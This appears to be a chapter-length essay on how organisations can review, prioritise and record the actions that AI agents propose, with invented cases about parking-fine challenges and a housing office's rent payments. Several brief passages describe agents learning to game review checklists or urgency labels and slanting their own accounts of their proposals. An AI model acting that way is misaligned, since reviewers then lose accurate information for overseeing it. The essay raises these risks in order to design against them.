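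The scheme also reverses the Common Rule's requirement that a reviewer justify treating a listed study as riskier than the list implies. The Common Rule's list deserves some deference because the government evaluates it at least every eight years and consults the public on changes. The retailer's list deserves less because it may be only a month old. A reviewer should therefore be able to move a case up to a higher level of review with one sentence, but should have to explain at more length why a case can move down.

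A panel is worth its cost only if it catches wrongs that a single reviewer would miss. Suppose three people spend two hours each on a case, at £24 an hour. That costs £144, or £138 more than one reviewer's fifteen minutes. Suppose also that one in six cases is wrong, and that a panel catches 90% of the wrong ones where a reviewer catches 80%. If *L* is the loss from a wrong that goes ahead, sending the case to the panel avoids an extra expected loss of

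> 1/6 × (0.9 − 0.8) × *L* = *L*/60

The panel is therefore worthwhile when *L* is more than £8,280. A false accusation that costs a courier £500 is well below that, so one reviewer should handle it. The threshold depends heavily on the assumed gain from 80% to 90%. If a panel caught only 82%, the threshold would be £41,400.

### An action that is trivial once and serious ten thousand times

Suppose one of the retailer's agents challenges the parking fines that the retailer's delivery vans get in a large city. Each challenge is polite, truthful and lawful, and takes a council official twenty minutes to answer. Nobody would convene a review panel over one challenge. But ten thousand would take 3,333 hours, or nearly two years of one official's working time, and a driver with a genuine grievance would have to wait behind them.

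The scheme for agents grades together all the actions expected while an approval lasts. If it graded each action separately, every challenge would stay at log only, a weakness shared by the Common Rule's definition of minimal risk. If the log-only limit is fifty challenges a month to any one council, the fifty-first goes to a reviewer, who asks how many more are coming and passes the case to the panel. The panel might allow challenges only where the delivery record suggests that the fine was wrong.

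The fleet manager wants the action approved, so the manager's forecast will tend to be low. The retailer can address this by making the forecast a limit. If the manager predicts 200 challenges a year, the software stops the agent at 200. The manager then has a reason to give an honest number, since a low one will soon block the work. The software should count by recipient as well as by kind of action, or someone could divide the challenges into "loading bay" and "expired permit" cases and stay below both limits.

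The retailer can choose a level of review without first settling whether small harms to different people add up to a serious one. Some people doubt that they do. Ten thousand customers who each lose £50 are not in the same position as one person who loses £500,000, and the panel may decide that their loss matters less than the sum implies. The retailer can leave that question to the panel because the panel is a suitable place to argue about it and costs £144, which is tiny compared with either loss.

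The scheme fails if the total is spread across organisations. A thousand small firms could each use the same agent to send ten challenges and stay far below their limits. Only the agent's vendor or the council could see all ten thousand, so a limit on the total would have to come from a review of the product.

### Who may declare a case exempt

The person proposing an action usually knows most about it and benefits most from avoiding review. The Common Rule does not say who should decide whether a study is exempt. An earlier version of the rule had the same gap, and HHS guidance on that version recommends that researchers not make the decision on their own, because they have a conflict of interest, although the regulations allow them to.

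The guidance also describes a faster arrangement, in which an institution could write a checklist of yes-or-no questions, with some answers clearly making a study exempt. The researcher would complete it, file it with the right office and begin without waiting for anyone to read it. HHS thinks such a procedure should be judged by whether it leads to correct decisions, and recommends recording the category of exemption so that auditors can check it.

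A checklist would suit agents too, but a question such as "Could this action harm anyone?" would let the proposer decide the case. The retailer's checklist should ask about facts:

> 1. Did the recipient ask for this message?
> 2. Does it make a claim about anyone else?
> 3. Does it offer, request or withhold money?
> 4. Has the agent sent this recipient more than five messages this month?

The action is exempt if the first answer is yes and the others are no. Software can answer the fourth question from the action log, and can often answer the first by looking for an earlier message from the recipient. To answer the second, a person or a separate classifier must read the letter. The agent should not answer these questions itself, because models tend to rate their own actions as safer, and a model rewarded for finishing tasks might learn which answers avoid a delay. A letter that fails the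 checklist can still go out without individual review if a standing approval covers it.

A reviewer should then read a random sample of the exempt actions and have the power to reopen any of them. If 2% of exempt actions should have gone to review, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. If only one in a thousand should have gone to review, a sample of 150 has a 14% chance. Sampling is therefore a good way to find a badly written checklist question, but it will probably miss a single cruel letter. The retailer will more often learn of such a letter from the person who received it, so each letter should say how to reach a human being.

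## Urgent cases: acting before review is complete

Most of the retailer's cases, such as a letter about a cracked table, can wait a day or two without harming anyone. The bunk-bed warning is urgent because children will sleep in those beds tonight. If a full review would take until Monday, someone has to decide what may happen before then, and someone else has to check that decision afterwards.

### When delay starts to harm someone

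A case is urgent if somebody would be harmed before the normal review could finish. If the harm would start in six hours and the review takes one hour, the case only needs to go to the front of the queue. If it would start in twenty minutes, the reviewer has to allow some action before knowing all the facts. An organisation can therefore have fewer emergencies by making its reviewers easier to reach.

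A commercial deadline usually doesn't make a case urgent. Suppose a marketing manager wants an agent to email 20,000 customers before a sale ends at midnight. The retailer would lose some sales by waiting, and it should count that loss when deciding whether a review is worthwhile. But the loss doesn't justify sending first and reviewing later, because the recipients would bear the risk of a mistake so that the retailer could keep its sales. The distinction isn't always clear, though. If waiting meant that the retailer couldn't pay its staff on Friday, the staff would be harmed, and the case would be urgent.

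Agents' speed also creates urgency. Suppose a supplier's agent offers the retailer's agent a discount that expires in ninety seconds. That deadline exists only because two programs can meet it. The retailer can have its agent ask for a day to decide, and let the offer lapse if the supplier's agent refuses. An agent can also create urgency by starting late, for example by checking a payment run ten minutes before it goes out when it could have checked at noon. Reviewers still have to treat that case as urgent, because the people affected didn't choose the schedule, but they should then schedule the check earlier in future.

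The proposer should therefore have to say who will be worse off if the action waits, from what time, and how. "We'll miss the campaign window" is not a sufficient answer because it doesn't identify who would be worse off.

### Four emergency paths

Medicine, defence, social media and computing all have procedures for acting before the usual review is complete, or for completing it much faster.

| | Unapproved drug for one patient | Autonomous weapon | Facebook or Instagram post | Emergency change to a computer system |
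|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of urgency | Life-threatening situation, no acceptable standard treatment, no time for board approval | "Urgent military need" | Exceptional circumstances, such as urgent consequences in the real world | The change must happen as soon as possible, for example to end an outage |
| Who may authorise | An official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually by telephone | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | The Oversight Board's co-chairs accept the case and a panel decides it | Often a small group of senior managers |
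| Deadline afterwards | Report to the review board within 5 working days | No later review; notice to Congress within 30 days | No later review, because the panel decides the case itself within 30 days | Each organisation sets its own |
| What nobody can waive | Consent, with a narrow exception | Testing and legal review | A written decision that binds Meta | Authorisation, though testing may shrink |

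The medical path has the strictest test. Michigan State University quotes the FDA's definition of emergency use, which requires all three conditions in the table. The last condition makes urgency depend on how quickly the board can act, so a patient who may die next week could qualify if the board can't meet until the week after. For a drug, Columbia University's *Emergency Use* adds that the physician must judge that the drug is probably no riskier than the disease, and the FDA must find that the patient can't get it through an existing study or programme. The physician then has 15 working days to send the FDA the written request that would normally come first.

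Under *Exemptions from IRB requirement*, a federal rule published online in the eCFR, the emergency use must be reported to the institutional review board (IRB) within five working days, and any later use at the same institution needs IRB review. UAMS, a medical university in Arkansas, asks for the product's name, the date, time and place, the patient's diagnosis and outcome, any harm, and a copy of the signed consent form. The physician can skip consent only in narrow circumstances, such as when the patient can't communicate and there is no time to find a relative. A physician with no part in the treatment must normally agree to this beforehand. If there is no time for that, an independent physician must review the decision in writing within five working days, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *FDA Regulations for the Protection of Human Research Participants*.

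WCG, a company that runs review boards, gives the example of a patient having a heart attack when the only suitable stent is an experimental one much like the approved kind. It seems fair to assume this patient would agree. WCG acknowledges that other patients would refuse an experimental product if anyone could ask them, and that a doctor may still use one to save their lives. So even this careful procedure can wrong a patient in a way that a report five days later can't undo.

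The rule against repeated use has a sensible exception. Under FDA guidance, it would be wrong to deny a second dying patient the treatment only because the board hasn't had time to meet. After the first use, the board has limited time to review the treatment, and the hospital shouldn't still be calling its use an emergency a year later. Boards also avoid presenting emergency use as approved. Some manufacturers won't ship a product without a letter from the board, so when members can't meet in time, some boards write that they know of the planned use and think it qualifies for the exemption.

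### The waiver for autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Some kinds, mostly defensive ones, are exempt. The rest need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. A waiver removes both reviews. Any of four officials may request it, and each would otherwise have reviewed the weapon at at least one stage, so it helps that a fifth person decides.

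The directive doesn't define "urgent military need", and it sets no deadline for ending a waiver or carrying out the missed review. Testing and legal review stay compulsory because the waiver doesn't cover the parts of the directive that require them. Deciding in advance which checks can't be waived is a good way to design an emergency path, but those checks still need people to carry them out. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two thirds.

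Other defence rules set expiry dates. *237.173-4 Waiver*, a procurement rule, lets the Secretary of Defense waive, for 60 days, a ban on contractors interrogating detainees. The Secretary must tell Congress within five days and may extend the waiver by 30 days if that is vital to national security. An older Department of Defense instruction let urgent policy memos run for six months unless an official extended them, and barred their use for permanent changes.

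Congress has since added a check on the weapons waiver. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance* (2025), in force since December 2025, requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon. The committees don't have to approve the waiver. The requirement also covers waivers under any directive that replaces 3000.09.

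DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 giving the Pentagon 90 days to update its autonomous weapons directive and requiring annual reviews of it after that. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, one of the memorandum's aims is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. In mid-August, three weeks before the deadline, the official list from the Department of War (formerly Defense), *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version with no changes. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the review process into law, though Liang described the bill's prospects that summer as uncertain.

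### Faster decisions at Meta and in computing

Meta's Oversight Board speeds up the review itself in urgent cases. Its rules allow 90 days for an ordinary case. An expedited case can take as little as 48 hours and should take no more than 30 days. The panel saves time partly by not inviting public comments. The board first expedited cases about two videos from the Israel–Hamas war that Meta had taken down. One showed the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, and the other showed a woman being taken hostage. The board announced the cases on 7 December 2023 and published its decisions on 19 December.

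Twelve days is quick for a reasoned public ruling, but the videos were news and would have lost much of their value by then. Meta had put both back behind warning screens before the board ruled. This served as a holding action, a limited, reversible step that prevents the worst outcome while review continues. Viewers could watch the videos, nobody saw them without a warning, and Meta could still have removed them.

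Under ITIL, the IT guidance behind the "standard change", an emergency change should get the same testing, assessment and authorisation as any other change, as far as time allows. Engineers may write some of the documentation afterwards and may have to test less. If a shop's website fails on a Saturday after an update on Friday, the usual emergency change is to restore Thursday's version. The engineers can do this without knowing what went wrong, and can reverse it if it doesn't help. Agents' actions are often harder to reverse. For example, people who have read a letter will still remember it after an agent restores an earlier version.

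Together, the four paths have most of the features an agent's emergency path needs, but none has them all. The medical rule provides a narrow test, a deadline for later review and a limit on repeated use. Each use also covers only one patient, whereas a weapons waiver can cover every copy of a weapon for years. All four paths identify who may decide, but an agent that needs a decision at 17:40 on a Friday also needs a phone number that someone answers. Computing and Meta's warning screens add a preference for reversible steps.

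### A proposal for urgency levels

The following levels are a proposal for agents. No organisation has tested them, and the times are guesses that each organisation should adjust.

| Level | When delay starts to do harm | Who must answer | What may happen before full review | Retrospective review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | After more than a week | The usual reviewers, in turn | Nothing | Not needed |
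| This week | In one to seven days | The usual reviewers, ahead of routine cases | Nothing | Not needed |
| Today | In one to 24 hours | The reviewer on call, within an hour | The smallest step that prevents the harm | Within five working days |
| This hour | In 10 to 60 minutes | The reviewer on call within five minutes, or else a deputy within five more | A holding action, or the full action if nothing smaller would work | Within two working days |
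| Minutes | In under 10 minutes | Nobody, since a call may not get through in time | Only holding actions that reviewers approved in advance | By the end of the next working day |

The faster a decision is made, the sooner it is reviewed afterward, because faster decisions rest on less information and a holding action may still be hurting somebody. The reviewer should be someone who took no part in the original decision.

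These urgency levels apply alongside the levels of review based on seriousness. If a serious case arises at the "today" level, the panel should try to meet by telephone. If it can't, the reviewer on call allows the smallest sufficient step, and the panel carries out the retrospective review.

The agent may suggest an urgency level but shouldn't set it, since it could learn that the word "urgent" gets a quick answer. Software can read many deadlines from a timetable. When it can't, the proposer names the person who would suffer from delay, and the reviewer on call can lower the level if the claim is unconvincing.

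Someone also has to pay for people to be on call. If each of two people answers within five minutes four times out of five, and their absences are unrelated, both will miss one call in 25. At 20 calls a year, that averages slightly less than one unanswered emergency a year. In practice, absences are related because colleagues attend the same events. The deputy should therefore work somewhere else, and the organisation still has to decide what the software does if nobody answers.

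### If nobody answers

The software can refuse the action, allow it or take a holding action, and each of these is wrong in some cases. Singapore's guidance on agents suggests refusal, which is a good default when the action is deleting a database.

Refusal is wrong for the bunk beds, because if the retailer's agent proposes the warning at 20:00 and nobody answers, refusing it leaves 400 families with beds that may collapse. One engineer's report may be too little evidence for the full warning, but the agent could send a holding message asking parents to keep children off the top bunk tonight while the retailer checks a possible fault. If the report turns out to be mistaken, some children will have slept on a mattress on the floor for a night.

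Allowing an action because no reviewer has answered in time is wrong when the action accuses someone. Suppose a courier firm accepts claims for lost parcels until 18:00, and at 17:50 the agent proposes a claim stating that the driver stole one. No reviewer answers, so the software sends the claim, and the firm suspends the driver for the weekend. On Monday a neighbour brings the parcel round. The deadline was only commercial. A claim that the parcel "did not arrive" would have met it without accusing anybody.

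A holding action can also be wrong, especially if the organisation assumes that holding always means stopping. Suppose a housing office's agent proposes an emergency grant of £900 to cover a week in a hotel for a family whose flat has flooded. The bank details don't quite match the name on file, and nobody answers. Holding the payment would leave the family with nowhere to sleep. A better holding action is to book and pay for one night at the hotel directly, which limits the loss to about £130 if the claim is false.

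Reviewers should therefore choose the default for each kind of action in advance, based on whether wrongly allowing it or wrongly refusing it would be easier to repair later. For a kind of action nobody has considered, refusal is probably still best, because the organisation knows least about the harm such an action could do. The software should keep calling people after it applies a default, since someone may still answer and change the decision.

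### Rent support at 17:40 on a Friday

The same invented housing office pays rent support directly to landlords. Its weekly payments go out at 18:00 on Fridays, and tonight's include £26,000 for 40 tenants of one landlord. At 17:31 an email arrives from the landlord's assistant, sent from an address the office has on file. The assistant writes that somebody has taken over the landlord's bank account and asks the office to send tonight's rent to a different one.

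At 17:40 the office's agent proposes to stop rent support for all 40 tenants. It has no tool for delaying a payment, and stopping support would at least keep the money from being paid out. But in this office's system, stopping support also closes the tenants' claims, sends each of them a letter on Saturday and makes them apply again. The tenants have done nothing wrong and don't know that an agent is considering whether to stop their support.

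The proposal triggers review because it changes what happens to people who never agreed to deal with the agent. The software compares the time with the payment timetable, sets the urgency to "this hour" and calls the on-call reviewer at 17:41. He is on a train and doesn't answer. At 17:46 it calls the deputy, who picks up at 17:48.

She reads the email and sees two possibilities. The assistant may be telling the truth, in which case the old account belongs to a thief. Or a thief may have got into the assistant's email and be trying to redirect the rent to the new account. She calls the landlord on the number in the original contract, because a thief could have supplied the one in the email. Nobody answers. She can't find out in nine minutes which account is safe, but she can avoid paying either.

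At 17:53 she refuses the agent's proposal and orders a hold on the 40 payments until noon on Monday. The tenants' claims stay open. A payments clerk takes the 40 out of the run at 17:56, and at 18:00 everyone else's rent goes out as usual. The deputy dictates a few lines for the case record and texts the tenants that this week's rent will reach their landlord late, their support hasn't changed and they don't need to do anything. She leaves out the reason because the landlord's bank trouble is private.

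The hold is easy to justify even on weak evidence. Suppose that late payment costs the landlord £300 in bank charges, which the office would refund, and that stolen money is never recovered. Holding the payment is then better than paying the usual account if the chance that a thief controls the account is more than £300 ÷ £26,000, or about 1.2%. The agent's proposal would have protected the money equally well, but it would have required 40 new applications and sent each tenant a frightening letter. If neither reviewer had answered, the software should have placed the same hold at 17:55 under a rule approved in advance. Without such a rule, the only options would have been to refuse the proposal and send the £26,000 to an account that was probably stolen, or to allow it and close the claims.

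The hold needs a deadline, because tenants will fall into arrears if everyone forgets it. If the case is still open at noon on Monday, it goes to the head of the office, who must either extend the hold in writing or release the money. The hold can't simply lapse at that time, because the software would then pay the suspect account.

On Saturday morning the deputy reaches the landlord, who confirms the assistant's story. On Monday at 10:30 the landlord comes in with proof of identity and a new account, and the office pays at 11:40. Meanwhile, the landlord's software has sent two tenants automatic arrears notices, so the office writes to say the delay was not their fault.

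The retrospective review is on Tuesday, within the two working days allowed. A reviewer from another department judges the hold by what the deputy knew at 17:53 and finds it right. It would have been right even if the email had been a hoax, because judging her by the outcome would encourage other deputies to gamble. The reviewer criticizes the office for giving the agent a tool that could close 40 claims but none that could delay a payment, and he recommends adding a hold tool with a limit of one working day.

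He also asks why the payments leave at 18:00 on a Friday, when the landlords' offices are shut and staff are going home, but nobody remembers. If they left at 11:00 on Thursday, a similar email would usually reach people with time to deal with it. Finally, he gives the office a month to agree a permanent rule for suspected account takeovers. If another case comes up before then, the office may place another hold, as a hospital may treat a second patient, but after that month it should follow the rule.

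### When the emergency route becomes the normal one

Critics of emergency routes argue that people will end up using them for everything. An urgent request gets an answer in five minutes while a routine one takes two days, so anyone with a deadline has a reason to call a case urgent. Each request may look reasonable by itself. By the time of the retrospective review, the money has moved or the letter has arrived, and a reviewer who can no longer prevent anything may not want to make trouble for a colleague. An agent makes this worse because it can produce requests and reasons to call them urgent faster than a person could.

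Emergency measures tend to outlast the reason for them. After the attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta temporarily made its software quicker to remove posts from the region. In its ruling on the Al-Shifa video, the Oversight Board noted that Meta had not restored the earlier settings by 11 December, more than two months later. Meta may have had good reasons, since the war was continuing, but when a measure has no end date, nobody has to give reasons for keeping it.

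The weapons waiver shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such a route. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or some had received waivers. The first would mean that the review was rarely needed, and the second that waivers had replaced it. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that an official, asked again in January 2023, would not comment on individual systems, and DefenseScoop (2023) got much the same answer that September. The yearly numbers of reviews and waivers would be enough to settle the question, without details of any weapon.

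Emergencies would still happen if the emergency route were abolished. The deputy would still have got a call about the rent, and she would have acted without a rule or a review. It is better to keep the route and count how people use it. For the housing office, five counts would cover most of what is needed.

| Count | What a high number suggests |
|---|---|
| Urgent cases as a share of all reviewed cases, by department | A department is using the route to avoid the queue |
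| Urgent cases whose deadline somebody knew a week earlier | Poor planning, which a change of timetable may cure |
| Second and later emergencies of the same kind | Nobody wrote the permanent rule |
| Holds past their end date, and retrospective reviews past theirs | "Temporary" and "later" have stopped meaning anything |
| Urgent cases that could have waited, in the retrospective reviewer's opinion | The test of urgency is too loose, or people are ignoring it |

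A low number of unjustified urgency claims can also be a bad sign. If retrospective reviewers look at 60 cases in a year and find that all 60 were urgent, they may not be checking carefully enough.

The office shouldn't conclude much from a single month with many urgent cases. If urgent cases average four a month and arise independently, about 2% of months will have nine or more by chance, and the chance of at least one such month in a year is about 23%. Two in a row would be much less likely to be chance. Even then, the office shouldn't set a fixed limit on urgent cases, because the case that exceeds it may involve a family with nowhere to live. The head of the office should go through the department's urgent cases with its manager and ask who would have been harmed by waiting in each case.

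## The record of a decision

The head of the housing office can assess whom a delay would have harmed only if somebody wrote down at the time who seemed to be at risk. A case record is a document that sets out what an agent proposed, who reviewed it, what they decided and why. The information it needs to include depends on the reader. An outsider may need to check the decision, a later reviewer may need to decide whether to follow it, and the people it affects may need to contest it.

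Suppose the retailer's agent proposes a letter blaming a courier for a broken table, and a reviewer refuses it after looking at the delivery photographs. An auditor checking the refusal needs the exact letter, the photographs, the time, and the reviewer's name so he can find out whether she had an interest in the outcome. A colleague reviewing a similar letter next month needs her reason. If she refused because the box looked undamaged on the doorstep, he should reach a different answer when the photograph shows a crushed box. He can't learn that from a record that only says "refused". If she had approved the letter, the courier would have needed to know that the retailer was blaming him, on what evidence, and whom to call about it.

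Information in a record that helps one reader can harm someone else. The auditor may need to see the customer's earlier complaints, but the courier should not see them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends separate views of a record for different readers, all linked to the same identifier for the action. In the paper's audit of 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, 37 clearly described monitoring traces, but only one clearly described a way to challenge an action. Companies may have complaint procedures that they don't publish, but these are little use to a courier who can't find them.

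### What existing institutions write down

US institutional review boards (IRBs) have the most detailed record-keeping duty. Under 45 CFR 46.115, a section of HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), an IRB's minutes must show who attended, what the board did, and how many members voted for, voted against or abstained. They must also give the board's reasons for refusing a study or requiring changes, and summarize any disputed issue and how the board settled it.

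The section does not generally require boards to give reasons for approving a study. Boards mostly have to explain restrictive decisions, such as suspending a study. The main exception is that a board that waives consent must document that the study meets the conditions for a waiver. Like the limits on expedited reviewers, this protects researchers better than participants. A mistaken approval could also hurt the courier, so the record of a decision about an agent's action should include reasons for approvals too.

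The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) checks whether boards comply. OHRP and FDA's *Minutes of Institutional Review Board (IRB) Meetings* (2017) lists failures such as missing minutes, wrong attendance, votes recorded only as "passed unanimously", and discrepancies about what the board approved. Such discrepancies would be especially dangerous with an agent, which may act on the wrong version within seconds. Boards need not record votes by name or write down every remark. But if a member withdraws because of a conflict of interest, the board must not count that as an abstention, since that would make the member look like a neutral judge. AAHRPP, which accredits research protection programmes, also expects minutes to show separate deliberations for each action and how long an approval lasts.

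Boards must keep their records for at least three years, and records of research that goes ahead for at least three years after the research ends. Federal officials may inspect them, but the section gives participants no such right. An organisation with agents could similarly count the years from the end of an approval. If a standing approval runs for four years and the retailer deletes the record three years after the decision, the agent will act for a year on an approval that nobody can check.

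A hospital ethics consultant writes for people who are still deciding what to do. The consultant's note normally goes in the patient's chart. ASBH's *Core Competencies 3rd edition draft* lists what the note should contain, including the ethical question, the facts and their sources, what the patient and others want, the options and whether each is justifiable, who should decide, and whether people reached agreement. Under the draft, the language should also be non-judgmental, so a consultant shouldn't call a family "difficult". A form from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the *Ethics Case Consultation Summary Template* (2008), requires the consultant to revisit the ethical question after gathering the facts and reword it if necessary. This step is useful in agents' cases because the agent usually chooses the first version of the question.

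Patients can often read these notes, because since 2021 US rules have required most clinical notes to be available to them online, promptly and free (Childers, Marron and colleagues, 2023, *Clinical ethics consultation documentation in the era of open notes*). The paper cites a study of ordinary outpatient notes in which 20% of patients who read one found a mistake, and 40% of those patients thought it was serious. Ethics notes may have a different error rate, but the study is a good argument for showing a record to the people it describes, who may be the only ones able to correct it.

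Meta's Oversight Board publishes its rulings with reasons, and when members disagree, a ruling can include the minority's view. Unlike the ruling, the minority view is not binding. It is useful mainly to later readers, who can see which argument nearly won and raise it again if circumstances change.

The European Union's AI Act requires a document of another kind, which an organisation writes before it uses a system at all. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-risk AI Systems*, public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers must describe six things:

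- the process in which they will use the system
- how long and how often they will use it
- the kinds of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- how humans will oversee it
- what the organisation will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain

The organisation must update the assessment when any of this changes and notify a public authority of the results. Under an amendment that the European Union adopted in July 2026, this duty will apply from 2 December 2027. For systems already on the market before that date, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly.

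An Article 27 assessment would help a housing office notice, before its first payment run, that stopping rent support closes tenants' claims. But it forecasts the effects of a whole system, and Article 27 does not require a record of rejected options or dissent. The assessment could supply background for a case record, but reviewers would still have to write down what they decided in each case.

### A record for an agent's case

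The record below takes something from each of these documents. It is a proposal, and no organisation has tested it.

| Field | What it should contain | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | The tool, recipients, amounts and full text, copied from the agent's request | Reviewers approve a "pause" and the agent closes 40 claims |
| Trigger | The rule or person that sent the case to review, and when | Useless triggers stay in place because nobody can tell which ones find wrongs |
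| Facts known | Each important fact and its source | A guess becomes a fact when someone copies it |
| Facts unknown | What the reviewer could not find out in time | Readers assume that the reviewer checked |
| People affected | Everyone whose situation may change, including people who made no request | Reviewers think about the landlord and forget the tenants |
| Options | At least one besides accepting or refusing the proposal | Nobody looks for a less harmful action |
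| Decision | What may happen, who decided, when, and any interest they had in it | Nobody can be asked to explain it |
| Reasons | Why, and which fact would have changed the answer | Later reviewers copy the result to a case that differs |
| Dissent | The best objection that a reviewer still held at the end | The next panel has to discover the same objection again |
| Conditions | Requirements that a person or a program can check | The agent keeps its permission after the safeguard has gone |
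| Expiry | A date, and what happens then | A temporary measure becomes permanent |
| Follow-up | Who will tell the people affected, how they can object, and what happened afterwards | The people affected never hear, and the reviewers never learn whether they were right |

The reasons field is the hardest to fill in. "Unfair to the courier" is an accurate reason for refusing the letter, but it gives the next reviewer little help. "The photograph shows an undamaged box, and I would have approved the letter if the box had been crushed" takes ten seconds longer to write and helps another reviewer see which other cases the decision applies to.

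A junior panel member may disagree with a director more freely if the record gives the argument but not the name of the person who made it, just as an IRB's minutes can record votes without names. But an auditor may want to know that the only person who objected was also the only one with no tie to the company. The panel could keep the names in a version for auditors and leave them out of the one that other staff read.

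### The rent-support case, filled in

Urgent decisions are the most likely to leave a poor record. *Documentation of ethically relevant information in out-of-hospital resuscitation is rare* examined Danish records of 16,495 cardiac arrests outside hospital. Only about one in twenty contained any ethically relevant considerations, and when there was an order not to resuscitate, it was often unclear who had issued it or whether the patient had agreed. Many of the other cases may have raised no ethical question the crew needed to record. The best entries were short but gave the relevant considerations and a clear conclusion, so a crew in a hurry can still leave a usable record.

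In the housing office's case, an agent proposed to stop rent support for 40 tenants after an email about a stolen bank account, and the deputy reviewer held the payments. The software fills in the proposal, the trigger and the times. The deputy dictates the rest in a couple of minutes, confirms the text at 18:15 and can't change it after that. The entries in the last column were added later, each with its own date.

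| Field | Written on Friday by 18:15 | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | At 17:40 the agent proposed to stop support for 40 tenants of one landlord, £26,000 this week. This closes their claims and sends each a letter. | |
| Trigger | The action changes what happens to people who never agreed to deal with the agent. Payments leave at 18:00. First reviewer called at 17:41, no answer. | Tuesday: he was on a train. |
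| Facts known | Email at 17:31 from the assistant's usual address says a thief controls the landlord's account and gives a new one. I rang the landlord on the number in the contract. No answer. | Saturday: the landlord confirmed the assistant's story. Monday, 10:30: the landlord brought proof of identity. |
| Facts unknown | Who wrote the email. Which account is safe. | Saturday: the assistant wrote it, and the old account was unsafe. |
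| People affected | 40 tenants, the landlord, the assistant. | Monday: two tenants have had automatic arrears notices. |
| Options | Stop support, pay the old account, pay the new one, or hold the money. | Tuesday: the agent has no tool for holding a payment and should get one. |
| Decision | 17:53, by me alone, no interest in the outcome. Proposal refused. Hold the 40 payments. | Tuesday: a reviewer from another department finds this right on what the deputy knew. |
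| Reasons | A thief may have either account. We can make up for late rent but probably can't recover stolen rent. If the landlord had confirmed an account, I would have paid it. | |
| Dissent | Nobody else took part. | Tuesday: the tenant liaison officer thinks the tenants were owed a reason for the delay. |
| Conditions | Claims stay open. Tenants get a text tonight. | Friday, 18:40: all 40 texts delivered. |
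| Expiry | Noon on Monday. Then the head of the office extends the hold in writing or releases the money. | Monday, 11:40: paid to the new account. |
| Follow-up | I will try the landlord again tomorrow. | Monday: letters sent to the two tenants. Tuesday: permanent rule due within a month. |

The two columns have to stay distinguishable because later facts change how the earlier decision looks. Suppose the deputy had tidied the record on Saturday to read, "The landlord's account had been stolen, and we held the rent until we could pay the new one." That would be true, but the reviewer on Tuesday has to judge a decision she made without knowing which account was safe, and he could no longer tell that she hadn't known.

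The tidied version would also mislead the next deputy. When a thief sends a similar email in March, she looks up the earlier case, sees that the email was genuine, and pays the account named in the new one. She would have learned from the original Friday column that she couldn't tell from such an email which account was safe, and that her colleague had tried to reach the landlord on a phone number that didn't come from the email.

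Nobody should be able to edit the first part, even to correct a mistake. If the deputy dictated "14 tenants" when there were 40, she adds a dated correction and leaves the error visible. Research boards have a similar arrangement for decisions made between meetings. If the chair suspends a study for safety, OHRP and FDA recommend reporting the suspension at the next meeting and summarising the discussion in the minutes, so readers can tell what the chair did alone and what the board did later.

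### Records that the agent drafts, and reasons that come later

The agent could draft the whole record in seconds, and it has often read more of the documents than anyone else. But the reviewer may then decide based on the agent's account of its own proposal. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that the system that acted may also produce the explanation and validation that people use to justify the action. In the rent case, an agent might describe its proposal as "suspend payments to a compromised account". That wording contains no obvious lie, but it presents the theft as certain and omits the 40 closed claims.

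Software should copy the exact action into the record from the agent's request to the tool, along with the tool's known side effects. The agent can add its own statement if the record labels it as the agent's. For a long file, a second model in a new conversation could list the facts and link each one to a source the reviewer can open. The reviewer should write her reasons before she sees anyone else's draft. The agent's proposal may still influence her, but she will have to put her own view into words.

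People also come up with reasons after they have decided. The deputy ordered the hold five minutes after picking up the phone, and she might have acted on a feeling that something was off. If she works out on Sunday that late rent is easier to put right than stolen rent, her argument is as good as it would have been on Friday, and later reviewers can rely on it. But it is much weaker evidence that she decided carefully, because she could also have found an argument for paying the new account. So if she gave no reasons at the time, the first column should contain "no reasons given" and the second should contain her Sunday explanation.

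Under this rule, a deputy who admits to acting on a feeling could look worse than one who invents a reason at 18:10. The office can reduce the temptation to invent reasons by accepting "I wasn't sure, and this was the easiest step to undo" as a good one.

### The cost of records, and who may read them

Long records take time away from reviewing. The retailer's reviewer already spends about twelve and a half hours a week on fifty cases. If a full record took twenty minutes per case, writing them would add nearly seventeen hours. VA acknowledges in its *Ethics Case Consultation Summary Sample* (2007) that the form is longer than most clinical notes, but defends the length as a way to make sure the record is complete. It also expects the summary to help consultants explain the case to families and teach other staff. Those benefits may justify spending an hour on the record of a dispute about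 a dying patient, but not on the record of a thank-you note.

The retailer could keep the full record for panel cases and urgent ones. For the rest, software would fill in what it can, and the reviewer would write one sentence giving the reason and another giving the fact that would have changed the decision. At two minutes each, fifty cases would take an hour and forty minutes. Hospitals also save time with standard text. In *Clinical ethics consult needs to be in the chart*, the bioethicist Nancy Dubler describes a note template with short ready-made discussions of the most common issues. But reviewers may paste the discussion and stop thinking about the case. If forty letters in a month have the same reason word for word, either the reviewers didn't read them or the retailer should have given that kind of letter a standing approval.

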